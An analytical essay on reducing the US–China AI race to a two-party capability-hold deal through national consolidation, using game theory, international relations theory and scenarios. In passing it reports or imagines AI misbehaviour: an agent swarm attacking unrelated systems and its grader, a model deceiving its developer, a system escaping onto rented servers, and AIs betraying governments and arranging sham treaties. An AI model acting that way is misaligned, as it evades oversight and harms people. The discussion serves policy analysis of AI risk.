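# Turning the AI race into a deal between one American and one Chinese project

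## The capability hold, the developers, and what consolidation means

A capability hold is an agreement not to raise the capability of frontier AI, the most capable models in existence, past a set level for a time. During the hold, researchers use AI at the permitted level to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend even when the systems become too capable for people to check. Several companies in the United States and China can train models at or near the frontier, and a hold has to cover all of them. Consolidation is one suggestion for making that easier. Each country would bring its frontier development under one organisation or one chain of command, and the two governments would then settle the terms between themselves.

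### Why stop at a useful level

The proposal assumes that AI becomes a strong research assistant before it becomes able to cause a catastrophe that nobody can stop. In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, calls the period between those two points the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". He argues that AI labour will probably speed up capabilities research massively by default. If safety research cannot benefit comparably, he thinks disaster is likely, at least if alignment is fairly hard and developers do not greatly restrain capabilities. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he lists such restraint as one of three "security factors", along with safety progress and risk evaluation.

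Nobody has shown how wide the range of capability that is both useful and safe is. Most of the skills that make a model good at alignment research also make it good at designing its successor, so a level high enough to be useful may already be uncomfortably high.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for acting now. He says that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that researchers need to understand, and Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Two developments persuaded him that the time to act is now. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been doing much more of the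 work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

Amodei's "pacing" lets training continue while giving companies time to make each model safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and asks for speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit lets capabilities keep rising slowly, whereas a capability hold keeps them at a fixed level. A developer who ignores the rule can undo either.

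How much time a hold might buy depends on who takes part. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by political will:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation and gives about ten years for safety work.
- Plan B relies on the American government to secure one to three years.
- Under Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on the problem.
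- Plan D has no real slowdown, only a small team inside a company with limited computing power.

*The current bottleneck is political will* (2026) tentatively estimates the risk of AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A. These are one researcher's judgements, and the exact figures deserve little weight. But the lower estimate for Plan A explains why people who worry about takeover keep returning to an international deal, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

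### Why one developer can spoil it

A capability hold addresses the danger from the most capable system anywhere. If four of five leading developers stop and the fifth carries on, the fifth still reaches the dangerous level, though perhaps a little later without rivals to learn from. Meanwhile, it wins customers and engineers from the other four. Each of the four can foresee this, so even suspecting that someone will cheat gives them a reason not to stop. Davidson and Hadshar, who examined what would change if Western developers merged into one project, describe the same pressure in the ordinary race, where competing projects have a reason to move fast that may be strong enough to make them neglect safety.

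A stock reply to calls for a pause is "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as the Center for American Progress quotes it. The Center nonetheless urges the American government to open talks with China on pacing. Amodei's plan responds to this objection by expanding in three steps. Anthropic first gives outside evaluators employee-like access voluntarily, then companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and finally governments try to bring in authoritarian states. He warns that some forms of agreement between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

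The longer the hold, the more developers it must cover. A developer eighteen months behind the frontier is too far back to undermine a one-year hold unless it speeds up, but it could easily undermine a ten-year hold.

### Who the frontier developers are

As of December 2026 the list looks roughly like this:

- **United States:** Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Muse).
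- **China:** DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen), which compete with one another.
- **Elsewhere:** Mistral, in France, is the best-known developer.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the strongest models. Which other companies belong on the list is debatable, since Microsoft and Amazon, for example, own enough computing power to move up if they chose. The US and China differ more clearly in spending than in skill. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone.

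Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models disagree, partly because some compare scores and others measure time. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put Chinese models 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. By October, the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. Tom's Hardware, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, reports Mozilla's finding that Chinese models anyone can download lag by four months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, says the lag could be up to nine months as American export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying take effect.

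Measures in months are more useful here, because a 3% difference in score can represent a few weeks of work or a year, depending on how hard the last points are to gain. Four to nine months is a reasonable working range for the gap, so even a one-year hold would have to include China.

That range, however, describes a race at full speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They split Chinese capability into a home-grown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes gains from smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the American frontier stood still, distillation could help Chinese developers approach it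 but would do little to help them pass it. Only the home-grown part could do that, and nobody outside China knows well how large it is.

### Four degrees of consolidation

"Nationalization" is a poor word for what a two-party deal would need, because it refers to ownership. A hold depends on who can stop a training run. Sorted by that, there are four broad arrangements:

1. **Coordination by regulation.** The companies stay separate and competitive, and the law sets common limits on what they may train.
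2. **Soft nationalization.** The government gains influence over the companies without owning them, through reporting rules, contracts, security requirements and early access to models.
3. **One licensed project.** A single organisation has permission to carry out the largest training runs. Other companies can still build on its models. Davidson and Hadshar suggest letting many firms adapt such a project's models and compete to sell access to them.
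4. **Full merger under government command.** Staff, chips and models pass to one organisation whose head answers to the government. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The second of these is the one already under way. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sets out a likely American path in stages. The government first gains visibility through reports, tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second stage is conditional permission, which gives officials a say over risky releases and access to frontier training runs. The third is operational integration, with classified development and government priority over chips and power. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if the government finds those stages inadequate or a crisis breaks out. The essay lists four possible triggers: a model that crosses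 a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Seizure would face disputes over compensation, antitrust law and the constitution, which no government could settle quickly.

By this account, the United States had reached the first stage and part of the second by mid-2026. An executive order in June created a voluntary channel for companies to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release, and rejected any licensing requirement.

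The essay's preferred term for China is "state steering". Chinese officials can already direct private companies through party channels, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so they have less need to take the companies over. A takeover could also drive away the engineers who make a laboratory valuable. China may therefore be further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, though closer than the United States to controlling its AI companies in practice. That seems right, but it rests more on Chinese officials' formal powers than on any case of them halting a frontier training run.

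### Which degrees produce a party that a treaty can bind

A simple test is whether one office can order every frontier training run in the country to stop, and expect the order to work.

A full merger passes, and so does a single licensed project if the government can find and shut down unlicensed runs. Regulation is a mixed case. The government is the only signatory, but several companies have to keep its promise, so the promise is only as reliable as the law behind it. Soft nationalization usually fails because officials build up influence one company at a time and in different forms, such as a contract with one company and a board seat or early access to a model at another.

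A government can control a company without owning all of it. In 2008 the American government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac through a legal procedure called conservatorship. A federal agency ran the companies, and private investors kept their shares. A similar arrangement covering every AI developer would pass the test without the government buying them outright.

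A harder case is the dispute over Fable 5, a model that Anthropic offered to the public in 2026. The Cairo Review reports that the government had access to it temporarily restricted because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. On its face this looks like a chain of command, since officials objected and a leading company's main product became harder to get.

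It still falls short for two reasons. The restriction concerned release, so Anthropic could go on training and could use its models internally to build better ones, which a capability hold is meant to prevent. The officials also improvised. Several agencies seem to have taken part, and it remained unclear who had the authority to decide. A Chinese negotiator could not have treated the episode as evidence that an American promise about training would be kept. That would change if Congress gave one office a standing power to halt training at any developer, even with every company still in private hands.

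### Calls for nationalization in 2026

Public debate about nationalizing AI companies intensified during 2026, mostly for domestic reasons. In March, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that nationalization did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", as Futurism reported. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, with voting rights and board seats for the public. Days later, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Altman had privately pitched a government stake to officials well before that.

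Others went further and proposed nationalization. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), would turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued against waiting for them to fail. A longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), proposed seizing them without compensation under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

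People who otherwise disagree have warned about nationalization. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told other executives that supporters of nationalization had the momentum. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts lost competition, favouritism and eventually a regulated monopoly.

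Few of these plans would consolidate anything. If the public held half the shares of every company, it would have a strong voice on several boards, but the companies would go on training rival models. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* discusses small non-voting stakes, which would give the public even less control. Ackerman's seizure could produce a national project, but only if the government then merged what it had seized.

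An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Elsewhere the word superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, shows that agencies use both terms, sometimes on the same page, and that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, for example, covers AI in general. A federal promise of American leadership in "Super Intelligence" therefore does not by itself mean that the government has announced a project to build a superhuman machine.

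## The argument for reducing the race to two parties

The case for consolidation as a route to a capability hold rests on six premises:

1. A hold works only if every frontier developer complies.
2. An agreement is harder to reach, and to keep, the more parties it has.
3. Consolidation leaves one party in the United States and one in China.
4. No third party can reach the frontier while the hold lasts.
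5. Each government can make its own national project keep the promise.
6. Consolidating does not itself destroy the other side's willingness to agree.

If all six claims are true, two national projects are more likely than today's many companies to agree on a hold and stick to it. Most published versions of the argument include only some of these claims, and several recommend consolidation for a different reason.

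Premises 1 to 4 are about the number of parties: who has to comply, how the difficulty grows with each added party, how many parties a merger leaves, and whether anyone not counted can spoil the result. Much of this can be tested with a list of developers and some estimates of their lead. Premises 5 and 6 are political and depend on how officials in Washington and Beijing would behave in a situation that neither has faced.

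Premise 3 depends on the number of projects and, to some extent, on the politics within them. Davidson and Hadshar point out that teams inside a single project could still race one another. A merged project with two rival divisions, each with its own chips and its own patron in the government, would be one party in name only.

The two political premises are also in tension. Tighter government control over a project makes the government's promise to stop more believable, but it also makes the project look more like a weapons programme to observers abroad.

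### Counting the parties

The simplest argument that more parties make agreement harder is that there are more relationships that can go wrong. Among n parties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight developers, roughly the present number in the United States and China, have 28 pairs, while two national projects have one.

Counting all 28 pairs of developers exaggerates the problem. With four developers in each country, 12 of the pairs are between companies under the same government, which can settle their disputes by law. The other 16 pair an American company with a Chinese one. If every company deals only with its own government, and the two governments deal with each other, there are nine relationships to manage.

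The number of parties also affects how long a hold is likely to last. If each party has a 5% chance of breaking it in any given year, independently of the others, and a single breach ends it, a hold between two parties has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of lasting five years. With eight parties, the chance falls to 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has a good way of estimating the real figure. But the gap remains at a more hopeful 1% a year, where two parties have about a 90% chance of lasting five years, compared with about 67% for eight parties.

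Assuming a constant yearly risk may also overstate the chance that a long pause holds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing even if everyone respects the pause, so a party advancing in secret needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. That plausibly makes cheating more tempting each year. If the risk per party starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point a year, the chance of the pause holding for five years falls to about 48% for two parties and 5% for eight.

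### Why eight companies are not eight independent risks

The 13% figure assumes that the risks are independent, so that OpenAI's departure from the hold would be no evidence about whether Anthropic was about to leave. That is a poor assumption here because the four American companies share a president, a Congress and the same intelligence reports about China. If the president abandons the hold, all four are free to leave at once, but the calculation above treats that single decision as four separate risks.

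A slightly better model splits the 5% into the chance that a government abandons the hold, taking all its companies with it, and the chance that a company cheats while its government still wants to comply. In every row of this table, each country has four companies, and each company has a total risk of 5% a year.

| Government abandons the hold (per year) | Company cheats alone (per year) | Chance that a hold with eight companies lasts five years |
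|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 13% |
| 2.5% | 2.6% | 27% |
| 4% | 1% | 44% |
| 5% | 0% | 60% |

Two merged projects with a 5% risk each would score 60% in every row. So merging removes only the extra risk of having several companies able to cheat against their government's wishes. If the governments are the main danger, as in the bottom row, merging the companies has no benefit. Which row is realistic depends mostly on how well each government can police its companies.

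The same model shows how much a merger could raise each project's risk before it defeated its own purpose. In the third row, eight companies have a 44% chance of lasting five years. Two merged projects have a better chance only if each has a yearly risk below about 8%. A merger that alarmed the rival, or put more aggressive people in charge, could raise that risk from 5% to 8% without anyone finding the increase remarkable. Premise 6, about the other side's willingness to agree, is therefore at least as important as the number of projects.

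Writers who favour a small number of parties tend to count governments rather than projects. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane for the view that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. It adds that a pause between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council. The council could admit other states later, but the paper argues that limiting the number of parties keeps the agreement responsive and flexible. This argument relies on premise 2 but not premise 3, because it favors having few governments as parties but doesn't require their companies to merge. The two powers also need assurance that nobody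 else is advancing, so the draft has them lead a coalition of many more states.

### Aschenbrenner's national project

The best-known early account of a national project followed by an offer to China comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the essay *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do).

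The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, though Aschenbrenner's quotation marks suggest he does not expect the merger to be fully voluntary. He does not think the government has to own the companies. The project could be a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with a relationship to the Defense Department like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

He describes his main claim, that the project is coming whether people like it or not, as descriptive, but he also argues that the project is the only sane option. He thinks private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful. He adds, in a point that resembles the case for consolidation, that Western companies may want to give up some of their lead to work on safety and would have to coordinate to do it.

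He views an agreement with China very differently from a capability hold. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, he calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks breaking out of one would be too easy and too rewarding.

Aschenbrenner compares AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building more. If both had disarmed completely, a secret crash programme could have given one side that advantage. He thinks AI is closer to the case of complete disarmament, because a lead of a few months might be decisive. In terms of the calculation above, he believes the yearly risk per party is far higher than 5%. At 30%, even a two-party hold has only a 3% chance of lasting five years.

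This is a serious objection to holds of any size, and reducing the number of parties does not resolve it. Its strength depends on how long a cheater could go unnoticed. If inspectors could catch a secret training run within weeks, the rival could resume its own work before falling far behind, and the cheater would gain much less.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years and use part of it on safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment. Once it is clear that America will win, America would offer China a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and give up building its own superintelligence.

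He supports consolidation on the American side and expects a formidable Chinese effort. But under his proposal, the winner of the race offers the deal, too late to prevent the race. Anyone who cites him in favour of a two-party hold is using his idea of a national project without his reason for it.

### Consolidation and the deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which both countries consolidate. It is written as a month-by-month history of the near future, with two endings. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

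China centralises first. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is six months behind. To catch up, the Chinese leader begins to nationalise AI research. Companies start sharing what they know, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. By August 2027, the collective uses almost all of China's AI computing power.

American officials draw up a similar plan that August in case their lead comes under threat. They carry it out only in the "slowdown" ending. There, OpenBrain discovers that its best model has been deceiving it, shuts the model down and loses its lead because it goes back to a safer, weaker one.

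In November 2027 the president therefore uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the top five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The other companies' leaders cooperate in exchange for a place in the merged project, which a committee of executives and officials oversees.

By December 2027 each country has one dominant project, just as advocates of consolidation recommend. China wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but agree on nothing. The engineers think verification could work, but neither government is convinced, and neither wants to appear to give in. Two months later, the president decides to try to win outright.

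In July 2028, after both countries have built superhuman AI, their AIs negotiate a deal. The Chinese system secretly betrays its own government, and the public treaty is a decoy for the real bargain. Both countries then start replacing their chips with new ones that run only a jointly designed AI, which enforces the terms. The deal is very different from a capability hold, because it comes after AI has reached the dangerous level and lets development continue.

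The other ending, "race", is a useful comparison because the American companies do not merge. China offers large concessions for a pause in November 2027. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while winning, and he turns the offer down. A deal follows in 2029, but it is a sham arranged by the AIs, which later kill almost everyone.

A deal therefore happens whether or not the American projects merge. But in both endings, the governments fail to agree while people are still in charge, mainly because the side that is ahead, or expects to be, prefers to race. The number of parties has little effect on this failure.

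*AI 2027* proves little about the real world. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is still one imagined path among many. *AI 2027* describes itself as a forecast and explicitly does not recommend its slowdown ending. Events have already differed from part of the scenario, since China's leading developers have not merged. It is a fair example of how consolidation might happen, but it can't be used to argue that consolidation leads to a hold.

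### A closer match, and a different motive

A short story in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes closer to the argument. In the story, AI takes over much of AI research in the late 2020s. The American and Chinese governments each consolidate their companies into a national project, for economic and military reasons. Then a frontier system escapes and starts copying itself onto rented servers, and the two countries agree to restrict the size of new training runs.

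In the story, consolidation comes before the deal, which fits the argument. But the escape happens in between, and it could have frightened the governments into an agreement even if their companies had stayed separate. The paper presents the story as plausible but not as a main prediction.

Elsewhere, the usual reason given for a national project is to get further ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how an American project might absorb other developers, which could lengthen the American lead and leave more breathing room. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

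That motive affects whether China would still want to agree. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, considers a law that would let the American government consolidate computing power, and finds that it could make a deal more or less likely. A stronger American position worsens China's prospects without a deal, which gives China more reason to bargain. But it also makes racing more attractive to the United States and leaves China less secure.

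Marsh thinks the effect of an American lead depends on which government is resisting a deal. If China is resisting, American strength might get it to negotiate. If China already wants a deal and the United States does not, as in *AI 2027*, a larger American lead makes agreement less likely.

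## Whether two parties cooperate more easily than many

Premise 2, that more parties make an agreement harder, is an old idea among game theorists and economists who study cartels. Their reasons apply fairly well to catching and punishing cheats in an AI agreement. The opposing argument is that two states may find it harder to agree than a larger group would if each mainly wants to stay ahead of the other.

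### Catching and punishing a cheat

No world government enforces treaties, so states have to enforce them on each other. They usually do this through reciprocity, or tit-for-tat, in which each side cooperates as long as the other does and answers cheating in kind. Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that reciprocity works well between two states and less well as more join.

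When more states are involved, each government has to understand more interests and predict more behaviour. Oye compares the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which two governments had to resolve, with the crisis of 1914, in which it was hard to tell which states mattered. A larger group is also more likely to include a bad partner, such as a government that cares little about the future or is too weak at home to respond to cheating.

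Retaliation also becomes harder to target when there are more parties. Oye imagines the prisoner's dilemma with 20 prisoners instead of two, where a confession by any one of them could convict them all. A prisoner who answers a confession by confessing punishes the 18 who kept quiet along with the one who talked. Those 18 then have a reason to confess in the next round, and cooperation breaks down.

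Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), add that someone must be willing to punish cheaters. Punishment burdens whoever carries it out, so each member of a large group would prefer to leave it to the others. But Axelrod and Keohane also think institutions can make up for much of this by defining what counts as cheating, collecting the evidence and directing the penalty at the culprit. Oye's example is CoCom, the committee through which Western countries and Japan limited technology exports to the Soviet Union. Its agreed list of banned goods kept members from retaliating over sales that nobody had prohibited. A large group with a good inspection body could therefore do better than two countries without one.

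More parties may also make it harder to agree on terms. In the standard bargaining model of war, two well-informed states that can trust each other's promises always have some settlement that both prefer to fighting. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) shows that this result depends on having exactly two states. With three, war can break out even under the same assumptions.

All this applies to governments but not to companies, because a state can punish one company without punishing the rest. If Congress gave an agency the power to fine OpenAI for an illegal training run, the fine would not release Google from its own obligations. So the problem of the 20 prisoners mostly disappears inside a country with a working regulator. It remains between countries, and merging companies does not reduce the number of countries.

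### How soon the other side finds out

The theory of repeated games gives a more exact condition for when cheating pays. Suppose that in each period, a country gets:

- R if both sides keep the agreement
- P if both race
- T while it cheats and the other side still complies

T is the largest of the three and P is the smallest. Each country values a payoff in the next period at a fraction d of the same payoff now. This discount factor accounts for both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends for some other reason.

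A country that complies forever gets R/(1 − d) in total. One that cheats gets T for the k periods before the other side finds out, and P in every period after that, because the other side goes back to racing. Its total is [T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the other side discovers cheating after one period, d has to be at least 0.5, so even a rather impatient government would comply. The minimum rises to 0.79 if discovery takes three periods and to 0.94 if it takes twelve.

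The number of parties does not appear in the condition, and in theory any number of sufficiently patient players can sustain an agreement. More parties can still make the condition harder to meet, because inspectors have more sites to watch, which lengthens k. The condition must also hold for the least patient party, who is likely to be less patient in a larger group. Oye notes that leaders in their final term tend to discount the future more heavily, so an American president in a final term could be the least patient party even in a two-party deal.

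How quickly parties discover cheating can easily matter more than how many parties there are. With these payoffs, eight parties who catch cheating after one period need less patience to sustain cooperation than two who catch it only after a year of monthly inspections.

Patience can also delay a deal. If a deal will last for decades, its terms matter more, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. American and Chinese negotiators who both expected a hold to last might spend a long time arguing about what level to set it at, while both countries kept training AI models.

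### When one cheat wins for good

The condition above relies on punishment after discovery. Oye points out that a game counts as repeated only if one round leaves the choices and payoffs of later rounds roughly as they were. Yearly military budgets meet this requirement, but a surprise attack does not if attacking first gives a big advantage, because the victim may be unable to hit back.

Secretly building a much more capable AI could resemble the surprise attack. If the cheater gains a permanent advantage before anyone notices, it keeps receiving T and never drops to P. However patient a government is, it would then comply only if R were at least as large as T, and R is smaller by assumption.

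The cheater would usually be unsure of winning. Let q be the probability that it wins for good before discovery. The condition becomes

(1 − q)dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty can be expressed algebraically. With the same payoffs and a 30% chance of winning for good, cooperation requires d to be at least 0.71 when discovery takes one period and 0.89 when it takes three. If the chance is above 50%, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

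Oye describes Thomas Schelling and Axelrod's proposal to reduce such temptations by dividing one large bargain into many small ones. The two countries could renew the hold every six months after an inspection, instead of promising to stop for ten years. This would limit how far a cheater could get before the next inspection, though it would not prevent secret training in between. Oye also suggests tying the agreement to matters on which the states will keep dealing with each other, such as trade. The threat of losing trade would deter a government that expected a modest advantage from cheating, but it would do little to deter one that expected to dominate the world.

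### What the number of competitors does to a race

If the hold fails, the parties go back to racing, so the danger of that race also matters. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race without any agreement, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

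Teams can therefore make up for a lack of skill by taking risks, especially when μ is small. They also feel some enmity, e, towards one another, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team then chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. The formula divides by n, the number of teams, because a team's recklessness matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n. A team with seven rivals will probably lose anyway, so it risks little by cutting corners.

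The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Eight teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 78% |

In every row, the risk is much lower with two teams than with eight. More surprisingly, the risk rises when each team knows how strong the others are, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This adds little to the already very high risk with eight teams, but with two it raises the risk from zero to 42%.

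A hold depends on inspection, so if the agreement collapsed, each government might know exactly how close its rival was. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a training run broke the limit.

More teams can make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. But this matters only where skill counts for much more than risk-taking. At maximum enmity, eight teams become safer than two only at values of μ where the risk has already fallen to about 1%.

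Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. Which teams merge matters a great deal. In the simplest case the risk depends on the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), so two teams with an enmity of 1 are as dangerous as eight with an enmity of 0.25. A merger between an American and a Chinese company would remove a rival and probably some hostility. Merging only within each country would leave the most hostile pair competing, and the gain from having fewer teams would shrink if the hostility between them grew. The model gives every pair the same enmity, so it cannot show how a mixture of friendly and hostile rivals would behave.

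### Relative gains

Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for security, doubt that governments care only about their own results, as assumed so far. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argues that a state's basic aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. Such a state will refuse a deal that makes it much better off if it expects its partner to gain more.

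Grieco expresses this as a formula. If a state gains V and its partner gains W, the state values the result at V − w(W − V), where w (k in Grieco's notation) measures how much the state cares about the difference in gains. If w = 0, it cares only about its own gain.

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that the number of states makes a large difference to this argument. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose there are n equal states, and two of them make a deal that gives each a gain of g. Each partner compares itself with the n − 1 other states, whose average gain is g/(n − 1). It has therefore moved ahead of them by

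g − g/(n − 1) = g(n − 2)/(n − 1)

If two states make a deal that gives each a gain of g, each one's relative gain is g minus the average gain of all the other states. With eight states in total, that is six-sevenths of g, and with three it is half. With two it is zero, because each state's only rival has gained just as much. If the gains are unequal, one of the two falls behind, so two states that cared only about their relative position would never both want the same deal.

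This is the most serious theoretical argument against premise 2, and it applies strongly to a capability hold. The gains would probably be unequal, because freezing the frontier would give the country behind a chance to catch up. The United States would become safer in absolute terms but lose some or all of its lead over the country it worries about most.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, caring about relative gains also makes cheating more tempting. If a country that keeps its promise while the other cheats gets 0, and w = 1, the cheater values its 5 points at 10 because it also values its 5-point lead. If cheating is discovered after one period, the discount factor needed to prevent it rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

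Merging companies does not affect any of this, because n is the number of states that fear one another. The United States and China are two such states whether they have two frontier developers between them or eight.

Later writers disputed Snidal's results for larger groups. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a debate between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that Snidal's result depends on two inaccurate assumptions. If Grieco and Mosher are right, adding more states reduces relative-gains worries less than Snidal thought, but their objections don't show that those worries are any weaker between two states.

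A better reply is that a state also has to consider what happens without the deal. In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) criticises Grieco for leaving this out. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it will, but join anyway because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Uncontrolled AI could be that enemy. How strongly this argument supports a deal depends on whether both governments believe in the danger and expect it to reach them before they could win the race.

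### Two great powers or several

Political scientists had a similar dispute in the 1960s over whether a world with two great powers is more peaceful than one with several. Kenneth Waltz argued for two in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), because each superpower knew who threatened it and could not leave the response to someone else. He added that neither depended on allies so heavily that losing one would force it into a war.

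Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They counted pairs of states, as the simplest argument for premise 2 does, but thought that more relationships made for more stability. States with many partners have overlapping interests, so an opponent on one question may be a friend on the next. A government that has to watch seven others can also give each only a fraction of its attention, and a quarrel can't escalate without attention. Deutsch and Singer still expected systems with several powers to break down eventually, but more slowly than systems with two.

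The Cold War ended without a war between the superpowers, which supports Waltz. But it is only one case, and nuclear weapons explain the outcome at least as well as the fact that there were only two superpowers.

The point about attention is the most useful part of this debate for AI, and it supports both sides. A government with a single rival can concentrate its satellites, spies and inspectors on that rival and so catch cheating sooner, but it may also see every new data centre as a threat. For a hold, the better inspection seems worth the extra suspicion, as long as the two countries have a regular way to resolve false alarms.

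### Which game the two governments are playing

How much these obstacles matter depends on what the leaders want. Oye, following the political scientist Harrison Wagner, advises first checking whether states that failed to cooperate had any common interest. If both prefer an arms race to arms control, a situation Oye calls Deadlock, no bargain is possible.

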